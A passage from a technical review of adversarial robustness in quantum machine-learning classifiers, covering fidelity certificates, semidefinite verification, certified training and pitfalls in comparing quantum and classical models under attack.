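$$\varepsilon_{\text{RLB}} = \min_{c\ne c^*} \tfrac12\big(\sqrt{p_{c^*}} - \sqrt{p_c}\big)^2 ,$$

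where $p_{c^*}$ is the probability of the predicted class and $p_c$ that of another class. No state within this distance can receive a different label.

Comparing outcome probabilities instead of states shows why. A measurement cannot increase the fidelity distance, so the clean and attacked states are at least as far apart as their outcome distributions. To change the label, the attacker has to produce a distribution in which another class is at least as likely as the predicted one. The formula gives the distance from the clean distribution to the nearest such distribution.

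The bound equals the one from hypothesis testing for two classes and can be better for more. For example, if the two most likely classes have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, the bound certifies a fidelity distance of 0.0172, compared with 0.0122 for the closed formula of Weber and colleagues. They had left open whether their condition is tight when the two leading probabilities sum to less than 1, and this example shows that the closed formula is not tight in that case.

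The bound requires only outcome probabilities, not knowledge of the circuit, but it can underestimate the robustness of a noisy device. For the one-qubit classifier, depolarising noise of strength 0.5 lowers the certified change at $x=1.2$ from 0.371 to 0.182, even though the decision boundary does not move.

If the circuit and its noise are known, a semidefinite programme can find the exact distance. It searches over all density matrices $\sigma$ for the one closest to $\rho$ that satisfies

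$$\operatorname{Tr}\big[(M_{c^*}-M_c)\,\mathcal E(\sigma)\big] \le 0 ,$$

where $\mathcal E$ describes the circuit with its noise and $M_c$ is the measurement operator for class $c$. The constraint requires class $c$ to be at least as likely as the original class. The programme repeats the search for each wrong class and keeps the smallest distance. It also returns the closest adversarial state, which the owner can use for adversarial training.

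The constraint is linear in $\sigma$ and the density matrices form a convex set, so the search is tractable and cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Guan and Ying contrast this with neural networks, for which exact verification is NP-complete. Linear models share this advantage over neural networks, since computing their exact distance to the decision boundary takes one division per wrong class.

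The semidefinite programme takes about $d^{6.5}$ operations per wrong class, where $d=2^n$ is the dimension of the state space for $n$ qubits. This is polynomial in $d$ but exponential in $n$. Each additional qubit multiplies the work by about 90, and 20 qubits require about $10^{39}$ operations per wrong class. Guan and Ying reduce the work by applying the probability bound first and running the exact search only on inputs that the bound cannot certify.

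The exact search covers mixed states, which are random mixtures of pure ones. If the attacker can prepare only pure states, the set of possible attacks is no longer convex, and the problem becomes NP-hard in general. A certificate from the mixed-state search is still valid because the search includes every pure-state attack. However, an adversarial state it finds may not correspond to any image.

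The software tool VeriQR carries out these checks. The user loads a circuit, a set of labelled states and a perturbation threshold, and chooses pure or mixed states. VeriQR adds random noise by default, or a noise model the user specifies, and then calculates the share of inputs that are both correctly labelled and certified. Users can choose the exact search or the faster probability bound. For MNIST circuits, VeriQR also displays the adversarial images it finds. It relies on classical simulation, so it can verify only circuits that a classical computer can simulate.

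### The certificate on 20 qubits

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the probability bound in a benchmark using 20 qubits of a 72-qubit superconducting processor. In one task, the circuit had to distinguish handwritten letters Q and T. In the other, it had to detect whether a 20-qubit cluster state, which is highly entangled, had received an extra rotation.

The certificate, calculated from measured probabilities, gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial state, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Guan and Ying report an average gap between the two bounds of 0.00296 for the letters and 0.00325 for the cluster states, measured in fidelity distance.

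How tight this is depends on the certified fidelity distance. A gap of 0.003 corresponds to an extra rotation of only 0.016 when that distance is 0.034, as for the one-qubit classifier at 1.2, but to one of 0.11 when the distance is close to zero. The distance refers only to the output qubit, so the gap partly reflects how far the attack pushed that qubit past the boundary.

They then retrained the circuits with the adversarial examples. Among the 20 per cent of inputs that previously had the smallest certified distances, the average certified distance rose by a factor of 4.22 for the letters and 4.74 for the cluster states. For small margins, the fidelity distance grows as the square of the margin, so these increases correspond to roughly doubling the margin.

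Part of the improvement may be a selection effect. Inputs chosen because they had the worst results under one trained circuit would probably have better results under any other, including one retrained without adversarial examples. Comparison with a circuit retrained that way would show how much adversarial training contributed.

These results show that the certificate is practical on a noisy device and that attacks can come close to the certified bound. They are not evidence of a quantum advantage, because a linear classifier trained on the same letters would have an exact distance to its decision boundary for every image, and adversarial training could increase its margins too.

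### Training for a certificate

All the certificates so far apply to a circuit after training. Andrews, Kim and Mishra (2026), in *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks*, incorporate certification into training. Interval bound propagation is a classical method that replaces each input value with a range and calculates the range of outputs that could result. If the whole output range has the correct label, no perturbation within the input range can cause a misclassification. During training, the loss penalises output ranges that cross the decision boundary.

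The ranges can grow more than necessary at each gate. Suppose the one-qubit input lies between 1.0 and 1.4 and the trained circuit rotates the qubit back by 1. The true output is $\cos(x-1)$, which is never below 0.921, but interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.772 because it treats the two amplitudes as if they could vary independently.

Affine arithmetic reduces the problem by tracking how the amplitudes depend on the same input, but it takes more computation. Andrews and colleagues implement both versions to compare their accuracy and computational requirements. They report that the trained circuits have certified labels for samples within the perturbation bounds used in training. The original method is classical and already certifies nonlinear neural networks as well as linear models.

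## What a fair comparison with classical models requires

Most experiments on quantum robustness test models against attacks rather than compute a certificate. In a scoping review of 53 empirical studies, Kustiawan and Ghauth (2026) found that researchers mostly measure how much accuracy a model loses or how often attacks succeed. Both numbers depend on the data, the training and the quality of the attack, so a difference in either number between a quantum and a classical classifier need not come from quantum mechanics.

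### Clean accuracy and flat outputs

A less accurate model can look more robust because the images it labels correctly are mostly easy ones, far from its decision boundary. Suppose an accurate and a weaker model classify 60 easy and 40 hard images, with these numbers of correct labels:

| | Easy images | Hard images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no attack | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| Accurate model, under attack | 50 | 5 | 55 |
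| Share kept | 83% | 14% | 58% |
| Weaker model, no attack | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Weaker model, under attack | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Share kept | 76% | 0% | 70% |

The accurate model keeps a larger share of its correct labels on easy images and on hard images, but a smaller share overall, because more than a third of its correct labels are on hard images. An experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing the models on images that both label correctly and by reporting accuracy with and without the attack.

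Flat outputs distort any measure based on how much the output changes. Suppose that, in a two-class task, an attack lowers a steep model's probability for the correct class from 0.99 to 0.40, and a flatter model's from 0.55 to 0.48. The flatter model's output changes only about an eighth as much, but both models now predict the wrong class.

Quantum circuits often have flat outputs by construction. Wendlinger and colleagues turn four expectation values into class probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the sum. Expectation values lie between $-1$ and 1, so no class can get a probability above about 0.71. A classical network's outputs are usually unbounded, so its probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 1.

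### The same inputs and the same budget

The number of inputs affects how much an attacker can do with a given $\epsilon$, so attacks with the same $\epsilon$ are not equally strong against a circuit that receives nine features and a network that receives 784 pixels.

Shrinking the data for both models removes this difference but may spoil the task. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024), in *Better than classical?*, examined 15 papers that tested quantum models on MNIST and found that more than half reduced the images first. At 4 by 4 pixels, 70 per cent of the test images also occur in the training set, so a model can do well by memorising. If two principal components replace the pixels, the points for the digits 3 and 5 overlap. A small change can then move an image to where the other digit is just as common, and if the model changes its label there, that is not clearly a mistake.

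The budget $\epsilon$ must also refer to the same quantity for every model. Programs for classical networks often subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a budget of 0.1 after this step allows a change of only 0.03 in each original pixel. Amplitude encoding divides an image by its length, which is 9 for an image with 81 white pixels on black. The same budget after that step allows a change of 0.9 in each original pixel, which is 30 times as large and enough to turn almost any image into almost any other.

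The solution is to set $\epsilon$ in the original units and treat all rescaling as part of the model, so the attacker's gradient passes through it. Each model can then use the input scale that suits it. This also matters for accuracy, since Bowles and colleagues found that their default scale was not always best for the quantum models.

### Size and training effort

Bowles and colleagues chose not to match the number of parameters because parameters play different roles in different models. Kernel methods and neural networks are not usually matched this way either. For robustness, testing classical models of several sizes would be more informative. The circuits in West and colleagues' work had far fewer parameters than the classical networks, so testing a classical network with a few thousand parameters would show whether small size alone changes how attacks transfer.

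Training effort is harder to equalise. When Bowles and colleagues varied settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate, the accuracy of some models ranged from near chance to nearly perfect. West and colleagues did not fine-tune their circuits for accuracy, which put the circuits at a disadvantage on clean images but, by the arithmetic above, may have made them look better under attack. Wendlinger and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning rate for all models, but they penalised large encoding weights only in quantum circuits. A fair comparison of defended models would also penalise the weights of the classical Fourier network.

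Chance affects measured accuracy more when the test set is small. With the 250 images that West and colleagues used for testing, an accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

### The benchmark by Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld

Bowles and colleagues tested only accuracy, but their study is a useful example for robustness research. They selected papers with at least 30 citations, drew a random sample from those that proposed suitable classifiers, and implemented 12 quantum models, including variational circuits, quantum kernels and quantum versions of convolutional networks. They simulated circuits of up to 18 qubits on 160 binary classification datasets and tuned every model by grid search.

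The classical competitors were standard versions of a small neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a convolutional network. Each ranked first overall when compared with quantum models of the same type. The two variational circuits with amplitude encoding came last in five of seven benchmarks. In other studies, this encoding performed best against transferred attacks, so its low accuracy is a confound in those results.

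Bowles and colleagues then removed the entangling gates from some circuits. A circuit without entanglement splits into single qubits, which a classical computer can simulate easily. These models often did as well as the originals or better, and a kernel without entanglement came second only to the Gaussian kernel. A re-upload circuit lost accuracy, though they caution that a better design without entanglement might have made up the loss.

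The same test would be useful for robustness claims. If a circuit resists attacks equally well without entanglement, entanglement does not explain its robustness. The test is harder to apply with amplitude encoding, because the encoding itself usually entangles the qubits. The natural control in that case is a classical model that uses the same kind of quadratic function of the pixels.

Their study also shows how selection can produce an apparent quantum advantage. They imagined 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best, alongside one classical model. The quantum models have a true average accuracy of 0.55 and the classical ones 0.65, but the published quantum average is 0.74. Of 55 real papers on quantum machine learning with the word "outperform" in the title or abstract, about 40 per cent claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported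 that it did not. Researchers who study robustness have even more to select from, since they also choose the attack, the budget and the surrogate. Fixing these choices in advance would reduce the bias.

### Signs that an attack has failed

A well-matched comparison is still misleading if the attack works properly on only one of the models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist of errors that had made broken defences look sound. The checklist includes the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had noted.

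An iterated attack should beat a single-step one. It should also have converged, so that doubling the number of steps changes little. In *MemLoss* (2025), raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowers a defended network's accuracy only from 52.23 to 52.10 per cent. By contrast, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence with a reported accuracy of 48 per cent under attack. Tripling the step size cut this to 26 per cent, using 250 steps then cut it to 10 per cent, and repeating the attack three times cut it further to 7 per cent. A different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary, reduced it to zero.

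Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found that PGD tends to get stuck below the highest loss at any fixed step size. Their AutoAttack suite therefore adjusts the step size during the attack. It also includes an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary and one that needs no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack as a standard test.

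Accuracy should fall as the budget grows. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square. No model can then label more than 10 per cent of a balanced ten-class test set correctly, so higher accuracy means the attack has failed. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, and accuracy should be zero for any model that uses more than one label.

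In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), this check failed for classical networks that read marks on ballots, where one iterated attack left 16 per cent accuracy at the largest possible budget. The paper attributes this to gradient masking under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. This loss is almost flat where a network is very confident, and rounding can make its gradient exactly zero. The bounded outputs of Wendlinger and colleagues' circuits prevent this saturation, so a careless experiment could instead overstate the classical model's robustness.

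White-box attacks should beat transferred and query-only ones, since an attacker who knows the model can also use a surrogate or send queries. Carlini and colleagues advise checking this image by image, because averages can hide exceptions. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used gradients from a smoother substitute. If a surrogate attack on quantum hardware beats one that uses the parameter-shift rule, the attacker may have used too few shots. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, no single procedure yet handles gradient masking in all four settings it considers: deterministic models, random models, models that combine several types of data, and AI agents.

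Most importantly, the attack must be adapted to the defence. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, and they think testing against any other attacker is of very limited use. They allow a defender to keep a secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot learn it through queries. Gong and colleagues' secret encoders would have to meet both conditions.

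Exceptions to the checklist need a good reason. Sabre's developers had excluded query-only attacks from the threat model for their classical defence, and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke the defence after fixing one line of its code.

A model can pass every check and still be less robust than a competitor. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports that its defence passed five such checks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the defence kept 32.91 per cent accuracy under a 20-step attack, while a network adversarially trained with PGD kept 43.43 per cent. The checks help show whether the attack works, but ranking a model's robustness also requires comparing it with a strong competitor.

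### The current classical baseline

An undefended network is a weak baseline because small perturbations can remove nearly all its accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defended models with AutoAttack. The figures below are for perturbations that limit the change to each pixel:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
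|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6 per cent accuracy on clean images and 75.28 per cent under attack. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 percentage points below that of the best undefended model. Bunzel argues that every robustness paper should report this loss of accuracy. For a quantum classifier, the equivalent figure would be how far its clean accuracy falls below that of a good classical model on the same task.

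These numbers hold only for the perturbation limits at which they were measured. A limit of 8/255 is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the 0.1 common in quantum experiments. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the accuracy of PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 falls from 46.95 per cent at 8/255 to 11.48 per cent at 32/255. The ranking is also hard to apply to West and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, which cover only two of the ten classes.

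In a more direct comparison, they found that attacks computed on the 200-layer circuit fooled ordinary classical networks, but adversarially trained convolutional networks kept high accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under the same attacks. The one-way transfer of attacks therefore depends partly on the classical network having no adversarial training.

### Controls in the main experiments

The table covers experiments that compared quantum and classical models under attack. It omits work by Lu and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, who mainly asked whether attacks on quantum classifiers succeed at all.

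| Experiment | Controls applied | Remaining differences or weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | Same full-size images; same optimiser and loss; one-step and iterated attacks; white-box and transferred attacks; adversarially trained classical networks | Circuits up to 19 points less accurate on clean images; far fewer parameters; circuits not tuned |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Clean accuracy of at least 99% without the penalty; same 256 pixels; same optimiser; similar parameter counts for the convolutional network and the circuits; white-box and transferred PGD | Weight penalty on circuits only; simple drawn shapes |
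| Wu and colleagues | White-box and transferred attacks; FGSM and PGD | Circuit 81% accurate on clean signals, convolutional network 97% |
| Nowmi and colleagues | FGSM and PGD | Circuits less accurate on clean data; 9 or 512 components for circuits, full data for the classical network |
| Zhang and colleagues | Classical network of comparable size and accuracy | Main score measures the steepness of the output, not the distance to the boundary |
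| Tariq and colleagues | FGSM, PGD and DeepFool | Quantum model more accurate on clean images; PGD steps barely large enough to use the full budget |
| Islam and Shihavuddin | Same eight features; same number of tuning trials; white-box, transferred and query-only attacks | Quantum kernel close to guessing on clean data in the main task |
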